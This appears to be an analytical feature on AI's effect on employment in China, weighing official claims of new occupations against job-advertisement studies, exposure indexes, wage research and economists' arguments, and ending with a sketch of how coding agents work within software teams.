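The claim that AI will create more jobs than it removes depends on how many jobs are created and lost, and on whether the new ones come soon enough to help the people who need them. The evidence officials favour is only about whether new kinds of work exist.

闫 reported from the October press conference that China had introduced 72 new occupations over the past five years and another 11 in 2026. The ministry recognises an occupation by adding its title to the official classification, which training and assessment can then refer to. It plans to write or revise more than 200 national occupational standards by 2030 and to look for new occupations regularly. Recognition may well help workers whose skills had no recognised certificate, but it does not create jobs.

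People often do a job before the government recognises it as an occupation. The government recognised AI trainer as an occupation in 2020, according to China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). The local news site iChongqing interviewed a worker named Lei, who had started training models full-time about a year before that.

Many of the new occupations also have little to do with AI. The 11 that the ministry and other departments recognised on 9 September include technicians who manage ships from the shore, sports data analysts and technicians for robots, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). Officials classify five as digital and three as green. Xinhua's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026) reported that the ministry had proposed 12 in July, including engineers who build "digital twins", or working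 computer models of real equipment. The ministry also proposed developers of AI agents, but only as a specialty within an existing occupation, so a count of new occupations can miss a fast-growing AI job.

Officials gave no matching count of occupations that had shrunk. Companies have made such a count harder by cutting jobs quietly and avoiding mass layoffs, according to Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026).

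*把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), a commentary on the news site Huanqiu, offers somewhat better evidence. It puts the ratio of demand to supply at 3.5 to 1 for technical AI specialists and 5.2 to 1 for robotics specialists. These ratios suggest that qualified people can find work easily, but also that most job seekers are not qualified, because otherwise employers would have filled the posts.

### A growth rate without its base

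According to a figure given at the October press conference, new AI-related job postings in the "new economy" on Maimai, a networking and recruitment platform, rose by 789.47% between January and July compared with a year earlier. Xinhua's account, as published by 闫, does not include the number of postings in either year.

Without that number, readers can tell little from the percentage about how many jobs there are. A recruitment site might have a million advertisements, of which 1,000 are for AI jobs. If the AI advertisements rose by 789.47% in a year, to about 8,895, and all the others fell by 3%, from 999,000 to 969,030, the site would have about 22,000 fewer advertisements in total, and job seekers would be worse off. If 100,000 of the million had been for AI jobs to begin with, the same two percentages would raise the total by 76%, to about 1.76 million, and job seekers would be much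 better off.

Even if the missing base figure were known, the increase in vacancies would not show how many new jobs were created. An employer can post one vacancy several times, never fill it, or add "AI" to an advertisement for a product manager it would have hired anyway. Some of the increase probably reflects such changes in wording, because it was fashionable to ask for AI.

Other sources report much slower growth. Xinhua reported that openings in the AI sector on Zhaopin, a large recruitment site, rose by 19% in the last quarter of 2025. China Daily's *AI reshaping how people work, create, collaborate* (2026), using figures from employment agencies and personnel departments in several regions, reported a rise of nearly 20% in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* (2026) reported that demand for AI skills on Zhaopin rose by 73% in the same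 quarter, while demand for editors, customer service staff and visual designers fell by between a fifth and almost a third. Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reported that monthly AI postings on Boss Zhipin, another platform, rose by 74.1% in 2025.

| Rise on a year earlier | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 789.47% | New AI-related postings in the "new economy" on Maimai | January–July 2026 | 闫 |
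| 74.1% | Average monthly new AI postings on Boss Zhipin | 2025 | Caixin |
| 73% | Demand for AI skills on Zhaopin | First quarter of 2026 | Caixin |
| Nearly 20% | Openings in the AI industry in several regions | First quarter of 2026 | China Daily |
| 19% | Openings in the AI sector on Zhaopin | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Xinhua |

All five figures show increases, so it is safe to say that demand for AI workers grew. But the Maimai figure is about forty times as large as the two lowest. "AI-related" postings are a broader category than openings in the AI industry, and Maimai's figure covers only the new economy. The official press had published the lower figures earlier in the year, and Xinhua chose the highest for its October report.

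Caixin reported in April 2026 that AI postings on Boss Zhipin grew by 8.5% in 2023, by 36.5% in 2024 and then by 74.1%, which together would put them at about 2.6 times their 2022 level. A few new graduates with doctorates from leading universities could earn more than 3 million yuan a year (about $440,000) training large language models. But a careers officer at one of the top universities in eastern China said that hiring and average salaries in the spring season were worse than in 2024 and 2025. Humanities students from less competitive institutions fared worst. This is one person's view of one region, though it is consistent with the high youth unemployment figures.

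The companies behind the boom are also small. Moonshot AI had just over 300 employees, MiniMax over 400 and Zhipu over 1,000, while China's internet giants each employ tens of thousands. Together, these three developers, among the country's best known, had roughly 1,700 jobs, very few compared with the 12.7 million graduates of 2026. Most AI jobs will be at banks, carmakers and hospitals that use the models, and these headcounts don't include them. Even so, Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, doubts that technology will provide enough jobs. He told Chan and Fu that China's tech industries may be innovative and productive without generating many new jobs.

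### Teaching the models

Data labelling and AI training are the new jobs most open to people without an engineering degree. A labeller marks up examples so a model can learn from them. An AI trainer may do the same, but also grades a model's answers and writes better ones. Lin, one of the workers iChongqing interviewed, compared her work to teaching a child. She labels text, scores a model's writing and rewrites it to follow company guidelines.

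Some people have moved into this work from jobs that AI now threatens. Lei, who had only a high school diploma, was working in customer service in 2018 and first tried labelling through an outsourcing project for a large technology company. A year later, a trainer introduced Lei to the full-time role. Officials hope for this kind of move, from customer service to training AI. But Lei moved early, when the job was still niche and, by Lei's account, did not require much education.

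More recent recruits often already have a profession. Hu Pingping, a former gastroenterologist, now works for a health company in Hefei, checking how a medical model diagnoses complex cases, Xinhua reported. In June 2026 the National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a greater part in labelling, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). CSET's introduction to a draft plan on industrial datasets notes that policymakers see data as a bottleneck, particularly for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world. As models improve, they benefit less from simple labelling, such as marking cars in a photograph, and need more work from experts such as doctors and architects.

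That makes the work more skilled but not necessarily secure. Novaknown describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, that pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours. A five-hour task would therefore pay 20 to 100 yuan an hour. The workers show a model how they would draft legal advice or judge whether a company is profitable, and the platforms keep broad rights to reuse what they submit. The work is piecework, and if it succeeds, the next version of the model will need less of their help.

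Local governments have paid to bring labelling jobs to their areas. In December 2024, the city of Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, issued measures that offer workers in data labelling and other AI jobs a monthly subsidy for up to two years. Workers get 800 yuan a month once they have stayed for three months, and 1,000 yuan a month after a year. Employers must show a labour contract, proof of social insurance and payslips, so the money supports formal jobs rather than the platforms' piecework. It is unclear how many of these jobs would remain without the subsidy.

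AI labelling jobs can still do a lot of good in poor places. In Qingjian, a rural county in Shaanxi, about 70% of the employees at labelling companies are mothers born in the 1990s, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai. Many of them grew up without their parents, who had left to work in cities. Yang Jianghua, a sociologist who has studied digital work in 19 counties, told the site that in such places the social effects of labelling often matter more than the economic ones. The work lets parents earn a wage without leaving their children. But it does little for laid-off programmers in Beijing, who are unlikely to move to Qingjian for a labeller's pay.

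The official accounts include no national figure for these workers. The National Data Administration reports the amount of data instead. By the end of June, China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets, and their volume had grown by more than 60% in three months, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Employment may have grown much more slowly, since sensors and software can add a great deal of data without more labellers. Farquharson reports that Chinese social media users complain of low pay, repetitive tasks and training certificates that employers do not value.

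Other new jobs involve making things with AI. China Daily describes Lu Guozong, an "AI content creator" in Shanghai, who produces films alone at a computer, with "no heavy cameras, lighting crews, or bustling set assistants". This is a new profession, as the newspaper says, but Lu works without the crew that a conventional film would employ. His job adds to employment only if cheap production leads people to make many more films, or if the crew members find other work.

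### Cai Fang's objection

Cai has argued carefully against assuming that the new jobs will be enough. In a recent book quoted by DealStreetAsia, he wrote that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation". Cai is an insider. He heads China's Labour Economics Society, according to Stephen G., and his 2025 article opens by citing Xi Jinping.

Cai reasons that AI eliminates jobs more directly than it creates them. An employer can cut a post as soon as software costs less than the wage, and Cai regards saving on labour as a natural motive for any business. For new jobs to follow, AI must first raise productivity, the gains must then reach households as income, and households must spend that income on something new. He argues that all three steps are necessary and that none happens automatically.

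A bank might replace 1,000 call-centre staff and save 100 million yuan a year. After dismissing them, it could lower its fees by that amount, leaving its customers with 100 million yuan more to spend, and restaurants or physiotherapists might then hire. But if it paid the money to shareholders who saved it, this extra spending would not happen.

The new jobs also don't usually go to the people who lost the old ones. Cai argues in his 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment* that better jobs go to workers with higher skills, who may even belong to another generation. Many displaced workers will move into less productive industries, with lower pay and less formal conditions. Some employers promise to close this gap by retraining workers, as JD.com has promised its couriers, according to TechNode's *JD.com founder says delivery workers will no longer be needed in future* (2026).

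Cai writes in his 2025 article that AI can speed up the founding of companies as well as the loss of jobs, so new work might arrive sooner than it did after earlier inventions. But these companies may need very few people. Xinhua praises the "one-person company", whose owner uses AI to do the work of a team, and reports that cities such as Suzhou are trying to attract them. A thousand ordinary start-ups would provide several times as many jobs as a thousand one-person companies.

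China's relatively low wages are another reason to expect slower job losses. Stephen G. cites a clothing manufacturer who leaves his automated equipment idle because it costs too much to start up, and relies on experienced workers who make better clothes. Such costs protect sewing-machine operators more than they protect copywriters, whose employers need no new equipment.

Cai wants the government to steer AI towards uses that help people do their jobs rather than to stop it. He also wants the government to side with workers instead of staying neutral, require humans to make the final decision on mass layoffs, and spend much more on welfare and schooling. The June plan includes some of these ideas, such as the emphasis on people and machines working together, but nothing as expensive as the welfare state he recommends.

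The cost is a serious obstacle. According to Stephen G., the central government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to help an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers. That is about 77,000 yuan each, so similar help for 10 million people would cost 770 billion yuan. Local governments had to contribute similar sums, and many are now deep in debt and late in paying their own staff. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years, by which time falling prices and weak demand might have become entrenched.

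### Worried households

The economists in that survey disagree about how many jobs AI will create in the long run, but almost all agree that in the near term it will lower incomes and further weaken already weak consumer demand. Some fear a spiral in which poor sales push firms to cut costs with AI, and the cuts reduce sales further.

Fear can start such a spiral even when companies dismiss very few people. Suppose a company of 100 people, all on the same wage, replaces ten of them with software. Local shops lose the ten workers' spending, except what they can still cover from savings and benefits. The other 90 fear they will be next, so each saves an extra 5% of their pay. That takes another four and a half wages' worth of spending out of the shops. A count of jobs lost to AI would include the ten, but not the spending lost or any shop assistants whose hours are cut as a result.

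Optimists can reply that AI makes goods and services cheaper, so households can buy more with the same income, though lower prices are little help to people who have lost their salaries. Prasad expects AI to raise productivity across the board, but he told Chan and Fu that it could also severely disrupt employment. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, is more pessimistic. She told Reuters that automation was pushing down wages and would keep raising youth unemployment, and that China could not cope without some kind of universal basic income.

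Shujing He told Chan and Fu that hostility to AI seems far less common in China than elsewhere, and that people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try AI businesses of their own. But such enthusiasm can itself be a sign of worry. DealStreetAsia reports that Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, attributes the craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026, to widespread anxiety about employment. People who pay for courses in AI tools because they expect to lose their jobs may well cut spending on things like holidays for the same reason.

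Households had reasons to save besides AI. Their homes had lost value, and graduates were struggling to find work before most employers had heard of AI agents. Chan and Fu do not say how much of the fear of unemployment is due to AI. Weak retail sales are consistent with the spiral, but sales would probably have been weak without it.

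## Job advertisements: which occupations lost vacancies first

Job advertisements can give a rough idea of where employers have stopped recruiting, which lists of new occupations do not show. China's five leading recruitment sites carried 287 million advertisements in 2025. Most give a job title, a list of duties and an offered wage, so researchers can follow an occupation month by month. Several teams have used advertisements to test whether employers cut recruitment most in the occupations whose work AI can do. Most of the evidence suggests that they did, and that beginners lost the most openings. It is much less clear how much of the fall AI caused.

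### How an exposure score works

To decide which occupations AI could affect, researchers usually break each one into tasks. They give every task a score between 0 and 1 for how much of it a language model could do or speed up, then take an average in which larger tasks count for more. The exposure E of an occupation with n tasks is

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is a task's score, w is the task's share of the job, and the shares add up to 1. The table works this out for an invented occupation, a clerk at an exporting company.

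| Task | Share of the job (w) | Score (s) | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating orders and customs forms | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Answering customers' emails | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Checking goods in the warehouse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bargaining with freight agents | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Export clerk | 1.00 | | 0.62 |

The clerk's score of 0.62 would be the same whether her employer used the time saved to handle more orders or decided that one clerk could now do the work of two. The score therefore does not mean that she has a 62% chance of losing her job.

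Research teams build their scores differently. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), an early attempt, used three language models to rate occupations from their descriptions in China's official classification. For their own index, Peking University and Zhaopin (2025) combined Chinese job advertisements with O\*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. One of their examples is the electrician, whose tasks include planning where wiring should go and preparing cost estimates. A language model can help with the estimates but cannot install the wiring.

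Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, took tasks directly from Chinese job advertisements and weighted them by how often employers mention them. Analysing data scores 0.75 and greeting walk-in customers 0.20. Java programmers average about 0.64, accountants 0.49 and food delivery riders 0.15. Because the methods differ, scores from different teams' indexes cannot be compared directly.

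An occupation's average exposure can also hide large differences between jobs. Tasks in the lowest-paid advertisements for production workers have an average exposure of about 0.17, compared with about 0.48 in the highest-paid ones, because workers in the higher-paid jobs write quality reports and coordinate processes. The riders' low score covers only what language models can do, not what delivery robots can do.

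### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

To separate the effect of AI from that of the weak economy, researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in exposed occupations with the change in unexposed ones, usually before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Advertisements | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
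|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| Unexposed occupations | 20,000 | 17,000 | −15% |

If advertisements in the exposed occupations had also fallen by 15%, there would have been 8,500 in 2024. There were 6,000, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 2,500 advertisements, or 29% of the expected number.

The estimate is right only if advertisements for both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Suppose many of the exposed clerks worked for property developers, and the property slump alone would have cut advertisements for these clerks by 30%. The expected number would then be 7,000, and AI would account for 1,000 missing advertisements instead of 2,500.

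Researchers can check whether vacancies in occupations with high and low exposure to AI moved together in earlier years, but this cannot detect a new shock that arrives at the same time as the technology. China had such a shock in December 2022, when the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within days of ChatGPT's release. Restaurants and hotels, where most work has low exposure, could start recruiting normally again, while office employers' recruitment had fallen less and had less room to rebound. This would have widened the gap between the two groups even if nobody had used a chatbot.

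The starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese companies released their own chatbots publicly during 2023. Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, therefore compared listed companies' advertisements from the years before and after the release of Chinese models. They found that language models led these companies to offer higher pay but ask for more education and experience. The companies also devoted a larger share of their recruitment to occupations that AI complements. Listed companies are larger and richer than most Chinese employers, and among them the requirements rose most at those with the most resources.

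### The Peking University and Zhaopin research

The best-known Chinese estimates come from Peking University's National School of Development and the recruitment site Zhaopin. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) reported that editing and translation scored 0.89 on their exposure index in 2024, up 0.09 since 2022. A group covering personnel, administration, finance and law scored 0.68, up 0.04. Job advertisements fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher scores.

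Sales and business development had one of the largest falls, with its share of all job advertisements dropping by more than five percentage points between 2022 and the first half of 2024. Software and hardware development, operations, testing, personnel, administration, finance and law each lost more than one point.

These figures are a poor guide to which occupation fared worst, because a fall in percentage points depends on the occupation's initial share of advertisements. If sales made up 20% of all advertisements and translation 0.5%, sales would fall five points by losing a quarter of its share, while translation would fall only half a point even if it disappeared. The Peking University team also acknowledged that industrial restructuring may have contributed to the falls. Sales recruitment in particular depends on how much customers are buying.

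*The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, drew on 1.25 million Zhaopin job advertisements from seven years. It rated accountants and programmers as highly exposed to AI and manual workers as less exposed, but stressed that exposure does not mean replacement.

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin, used other Zhaopin data to compare job applications before and after ChatGPT's release (*How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, 2025). They found that applications for highly exposed jobs had risen, while employers replied to a smaller proportion of them and gave fewer favourable answers. The advertisements also listed more tasks and more complex skills.

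Zhang and Li see a benefit in this. In exposed occupations, fewer people were applying for jobs below their level of education, and successful applicants fitted the jobs better. But employers with more applicants to choose from would get better matches even if AI did nothing to improve recruitment, and the applicants they turned down still need work. Matching got worse in the market as a whole. Peking University and Zhaopin's report on mismatch (2025), which covers 1.62 million pairs of applicants and jobs from January 2021 to July 2025, found that almost 60% of the applicants who came close to being hired were overqualified.

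### Fewer openings for beginners

By June 2026 Zhang had concluded that AI's main effect was on entry-level hiring. In an interview for Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), she said companies preferred to freeze or reduce outside hiring and keep their existing staff. When companies made small layoffs, many of the workers found new jobs quickly. She also pointed to stable employment and unemployment rates, though these are weak evidence about particular occupations.

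ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) provides stronger support, using 743 million job advertisements posted between 2022 and April 2026. Recruitment fell as exposure to AI rose, and it fell five times as steeply for jobs asking for one to three years of experience as for those asking for five to ten. Among jobs paying more than 12,000 yuan a month, advertisements for exposed work grew.

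ShanghaiTech's explanation is that beginners used to learn by doing simple work, such as document entry and basic bookkeeping. If software does this work, an employer has less reason to pay someone to practise on it. Many advertised jobs are still nominally open to beginners but involve more complex work. A graduate may therefore see many vacancies but have little chance of getting one.

Monthly recruitment data from 2022 and 2023 suggest that routine occupations began losing vacancies early. In a difference-in-differences comparison around ChatGPT's release, employers reduced recruitment for routine occupations much more than for non-routine ones. The effect was stronger for jobs that required no experience, and in private companies and traditional industries. Recruitment fell most for office work that follows fixed steps or processes information, and changed little for work that depends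 on personal contact and complex decisions. But the comparison covers only about a year after the release, which was also the first year after zero-Covid.

Some entry-level work may have moved to less secure contracts. *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, by Liu, Zhang and Tian, examines job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. Companies whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher (a sizeable but ordinary difference between companies) had a 1.13 percentage point higher share of flexible workers in their recruitment. They recruited fewer full-time staff with little education or experience, and more flexible workers with similar backgrounds. The paper argues that AI simplifies tasks enough for companies to give them to cheaper temporary workers. Most of the period predates language models, so the result concerns AI in general.

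### Two interpretations of one database

Chen and colleagues appear to have used the same database as ShanghaiTech. Both describe 116 million distinct job descriptions, 20,721 standard requirements and 44,479 standard tasks. Their findings are therefore not independent where they agree, and they draw different conclusions about the cause.

Chen and colleagues collected 752.6 million advertisements posted on five sites between January 2022 and June 2026. For their main comparison, they used the two largest sites and measured how the share of advertisements for each of 962 occupations changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026. On average, an occupation with an exposure score of 0.6 lost about a third of its share relative to one with a score of 0.3. The estimated slope between exposure and the logarithm of the share is −1.33, with a standard error of 0.46, so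 chance is an unlikely explanation. But exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation between occupations, and many exposed occupations grew while many unexposed ones shrank.

Tasks exposed to AI also became less common in advertisements, but they declined more slowly than the occupations built around them because the same tasks appear in other jobs. A company that stops advertising for a copywriter may still expect its marketing manager to write copy. Within the occupations that employers still advertised, the mix of exposed and unexposed tasks stayed much the same.

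ShanghaiTech also estimated how many advertisements AI had removed. It treated September to December 2023 as the period before AI had an effect, and compared exposed occupations with the least exposed on-site jobs. By this measure, recruitment in exposed occupations was 2.6% below the expected level in 2024, 30.1% below in 2025 and 16.9% below in early 2026. The shortfall since the end of 2023 totalled about 13.6 million advertisements.

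ShanghaiTech presents these gaps as the effect of AI, with the effect of the economic cycle removed. Chen and colleagues say the pattern is as consistent with a weak economy as with technology. Their caution seems right, because a slump may affect office jobs and on-site jobs differently. The end-of-2023 baseline is also a problem, because ChatGPT had been out for a year by then.

Chen and colleagues ran one test that strengthens the case for AI as a cause. They removed property, construction, and information and software from the data because these industries had slumps of their own, and recruitment still shifted away from AI-exposed work. Those slumps therefore cannot fully explain the shift, though other office employers may also have been short of customers.

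In a separate count by the accounting firm PwC, *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), the most exposed quarter of occupations had 0.53 advertisements in 2025 for every one in 2018, while the least exposed quarter had 1.16. This long-run pattern is consistent with ShanghaiTech's findings, but the results for 2025 differ. Between 2024 and 2025, PwC found that advertisements rose in the most exposed quarter, to about 4.6 million, and fell in less exposed occupations, whereas ShanghaiTech found its largest gap that year.

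PwC, a consultancy, made a simple count and did not try to separate AI from other causes, such as the pandemic and the government's crackdown on technology companies, both of which fall in the period since 2018. Its source is also much smaller, with under 8 million advertisements in 2025 against the 287 million that Chen and colleagues collected, though their total includes many repeated postings. PwC warns that its data over-represent formal industries such as finance and technology. Even so, the disagreement over 2025 is a good reason not to rely on ShanghaiTech's figure of 30.1%.

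### Pay

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect on pay, using almost 5 million job advertisements posted in Beijing between 2018 and 2024. They compared 1,383 neighbourhoods rather than occupations. A neighbourhood full of software and finance companies has high exposure to generative AI, while one with warehouses and old factories has low exposure. They fixed each neighbourhood's exposure at its 2018 level so that later changes in recruitment could not affect it.

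After 2022, average advertised pay in a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed than another was about 14% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The estimate hardly changed when they allowed for technology regulation, the recovery from Covid and the property slump. When they shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, only two shuffles gave a more extreme result.

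The year-by-year estimates are less clear. The effect was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, though chance could explain the 2024 figure. He and colleagues suggest that workers and employers may have been adjusting. Before 2022, pay trends in the more and less exposed neighbourhoods did not differ significantly, as the method requires. But pay in the most exposed group had peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else had already begun to lower it.

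Average advertised pay in a neighbourhood can also fall without any employer cutting pay. This happens, for example, if a software company stops advertising for senior engineers at 40,000 yuan a month but still advertises for testers at 12,000. Advertisements also do not show what the successful candidate earned.

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists, used a different measure and found a more positive result. They counted 1.6 million advertisements for AI jobs between 2016 and 2024 and matched them by city with a national household survey. Wages were about 0.2 to 0.3% higher in cities with 1,000 more AI advertisements. The gains were concentrated in the west and in established AI centres such as Beijing and Shenzhen.

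The study measures demand for AI skills, not jobs lost to AI. A city with many AI companies may have higher wages because its engineers spend money in local shops, or because it was already becoming richer in ways that the study's controls missed. The wage data end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT's release.

No study here counts dismissals, and the table shows what each one measures instead.

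| Study | What it measures | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University and Zhaopin, from Li | Shares of advertisements | 2022–2024 | Larger falls where exposure was higher |
| Chen and colleagues | Shares of advertisements | End of 2023 to early 2026 | Exposed occupations lost share |
| ShanghaiTech University | Advertisements compared with low-exposure jobs | End of 2023 to early 2026 | Gap of 16.9% in early 2026 |
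| PwC | Number of advertisements | 2018–2025 | Most exposed quarter fell by almost half |
| He and colleagues | Advertised pay in Beijing | 2020–2024 | About 14% lower in more exposed areas |
| Fang and colleagues | Demand for AI skills and wages | 2016–2022 | Slightly higher wages where AI recruitment grew |

PwC also counted 494,000 advertisements for jobs requiring AI skills in 2025. This was below the peak of about 768,000 in 2021, though they made up a growing share of all advertisements.

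### Which occupations lost most

The studies roughly rank occupations by the size of their vacancy losses, but they provide little evidence of which occupation began to decline first. They group jobs differently, and most compare only two periods.

The evidence for early losses is strongest in writing, editing and translation. These occupations had the highest exposure in Peking University's index, and ShanghaiTech put copywriting and translation among the occupations with the largest total reductions. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of Chinese vacancies from September 2021 to August 2023, which found that demand for skills in documentation, design and making images had already fallen significantly after ChatGPT appeared. The paper's review of foreign research also found that demand for freelance writers and translators had fallen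 by 20 to 50%. China's weak economy cannot explain a similar fall on international platforms.

Basic customer service and telephone sales probably come next. ShanghaiTech reported large falls in both and judged that a model could do almost all of a telephone agent's tasks. Junior accounting, administration and personnel work follow, based on evidence from both Peking University and ShanghaiTech. Almost every company has these jobs, so they also disappear when companies close or cut costs.

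The evidence on programming is less clear. Both teams found a decline in vacancies, but the ShanghaiTech team found it mainly in junior posts and described demand for experienced Java engineers as resilient. Technology companies also had reasons other than AI to recruit less, including the government crackdown that began in 2021.

AI's effect is least certain in sales. Sales lost a larger share of advertisements than other fields in Peking University's figures, and Chen and colleagues also found some of their largest falls there, but they noted that weak demand would produce the same result. ShanghaiTech treated telephone sales as highly replaceable, and selling to large clients as work in which AI helps people.

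Nurses, security guards and domestic workers, whose jobs require them to be present, are among the least exposed to AI. ShanghaiTech expects demand for them to keep growing. Advertisements for freight drivers also fell despite their low exposure, and ShanghaiTech attributed that decline to the freight business.

### Skill levels

The studies disagree about whether AI mainly reduces mid-skill work. Caixin's *Beware AI’s ‘Dumbbell Effect’ on Jobs* (2025) cited Peking University research which found that high-skill and low-skill openings grew while mid-skill openings declined. The high-skill jobs include algorithm engineers, the low-skill jobs include data labellers, and the shrinking middle includes administrative clerks and legal assistants.

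ShanghaiTech's figures on pay partly support this. The decline was steepest in exposed jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, the most common pay band. About a third of the advertisements that Chen and colleagues collected were in this band, and only a tenth offered less. The decline by education, however, does not fit the dumbbell pattern, because it was steepest for exposed jobs that asked for a vocational college diploma or less, smaller for those that asked for a bachelor's degree, and smallest for those that asked for a postgraduate degree.

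He and colleagues found almost the reverse for pay in Beijing. AI exposure was associated with higher advertised pay in jobs requiring little education, and with lower advertised pay in jobs requiring a master's degree or more. They argue that AI lets less qualified people do work that once required an expensive expert. But the pay result was not statistically significant when they used the stricter before-and-after method.

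The disagreement is partly about what "skill" means. A legal assistant with a law degree, modest pay and mostly routine tasks is highly skilled by education, middling by pay and low-skilled by task. The number of jobs and the pay they offer can also move in different directions. For example, employers could recruit a larger number of experienced engineers but offer each of them less, because more engineers are looking for work. The evidence that experience protects workers is better than the evidence that education does.

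### Women and men

Women are more likely than men to work in occupations exposed to generative AI, mainly because many have clerical, administrative and business support jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in a March 2026 brief that generative AI could affect 29% of female-dominated occupations and 16% of male-dominated ones. In the category with the highest risk of automation, the figures were 16% and 3%. In another release about the brief, the ILO added that women remain underrepresented in technology and science, where AI may create work.

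These global estimates measure exposure, not job losses among women. Chinese research on earlier technology is more encouraging. Li Lixing and Mo Yiqing (2025) used population surveys, including those of 2005, 2010 and 2015, and applications on a recruitment site. They found that women made up a relatively high share of workers in occupations exposed to AI, and that gender gaps in pay and working hours had narrowed in those occupations. Fang and colleagues found that local demand for AI skills raised women's wages and had no measurable effect on men's. The women who gained were mostly in clerical, service and production jobs.

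The size of that gain is uncertain, because the paper's summary gives 0.5 to 0.7% for every 1,000 AI advertisements, while its introduction gives 0.5 to 3%. More importantly, most of this evidence predates chatbots. Earlier software may have helped clerks find records faster, but a language model can also write their letters. Women's past gains in clerical work are therefore weak evidence of how they will fare next.

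### Weaknesses in the evidence

Not every advertisement leads to a hire, and the recruitment sites carry a disproportionate share of city and office jobs. Information and software companies accounted for 13% of the advertisements that Chen and colleagues collected, but only 1.7% of employment in the 2020 census. Farming accounted for a fifth of employment but almost none of the advertisements.

The number of job advertisements can also fall when a company keeps every post. Suppose a company employs 100 clerks, 15 of whom leave each year, and it advertises to replace them. If the job market worsens and only eight risk leaving, the company will post eight advertisements instead of 15 and still employ 100 clerks. Graduates then have fewer openings, just as they would if the company had cut posts, but AI may have played no part in the decline.

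The weak economy also makes it hard to interpret the concentration of losses among beginners. Employers short of money often stop recruiting trainees before they dismiss experienced staff, because trainees cost money before they become useful. Both AI and an ordinary slump would therefore be expected to reduce junior posts. Comparing similar companies that did and did not adopt AI would provide more convincing evidence. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), in a review of research on AI and inequality, call for better measurement of actual adoption, since exposure scores measure only what the technology could do.

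Much of the data is also old. The Beijing study's data end in 2024, as do those behind the best-known Peking University estimates. At that time, a typical office worker might have used a chatbot to draft a letter. By 2026, agents could complete much longer tasks, so the earlier studies probably understate what AI can now replace. ShanghaiTech's data do extend into 2026, but its estimated gap narrowed that year even as the technology improved. ShanghaiTech attributes this to companies resuming hiring after cutting too much in 2025. Its 2026 figure also covers only January to April, which include the busy recruitment period after the Chinese New Year, so a fair comparison would need the same months of 2025.

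Payroll records would be stronger evidence than job advertisements because they show who has a job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe American payroll research in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Danish records showed no effect larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. Chen and colleagues note that China largely lacks comparable tools for tracking its labour market.

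## Programmers

Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old software engineer in Beijing, lost his job two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. The company laid off about 160 of his colleagues at the same time. Chan and Fu describe cases like his as increasingly common.

They do not name the employer, quote its reason for the cuts or say how many of the 160 wrote software. If most of them worked in sales or customer service, AI that writes code could explain only a small part of the cuts. The company may have lost a large client, run short of money or abandoned a product. But the boss's question shows that management was thinking about AI. Fei also recalled that his bosses considered AI close enough to perfect at programming when he still had doubts, and managers who believe this can cut jobs even if they are wrong.

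The two-week gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fei's boss may have asked the question after the company had decided on the cuts, perhaps to find out how the remaining staff would cope. Layoffs take time to prepare. China's Labour Contract Law generally requires an employer planning to lay off 20 or more people to give the union or the staff 30 days' notice, although companies often avoid this by negotiating each departure separately. The employer also has to choose whom to dismiss and find money for severance.

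### How coding agents change a software team

Early AI tools for programmers suggested a line or a short block of code, which the programmer checked and fitted into the program. A coding agent works on the whole project. Suppose a food delivery company wants its discount vouchers to expire after 30 days. A programmer passes the request to the agent, which searches the code for every place that handles vouchers, plans the changes and edits the files. It then writes and runs tests. If a test fails, it uses the error message to correct its work and tries again. Finally, it submits the change for a programmer to approve.

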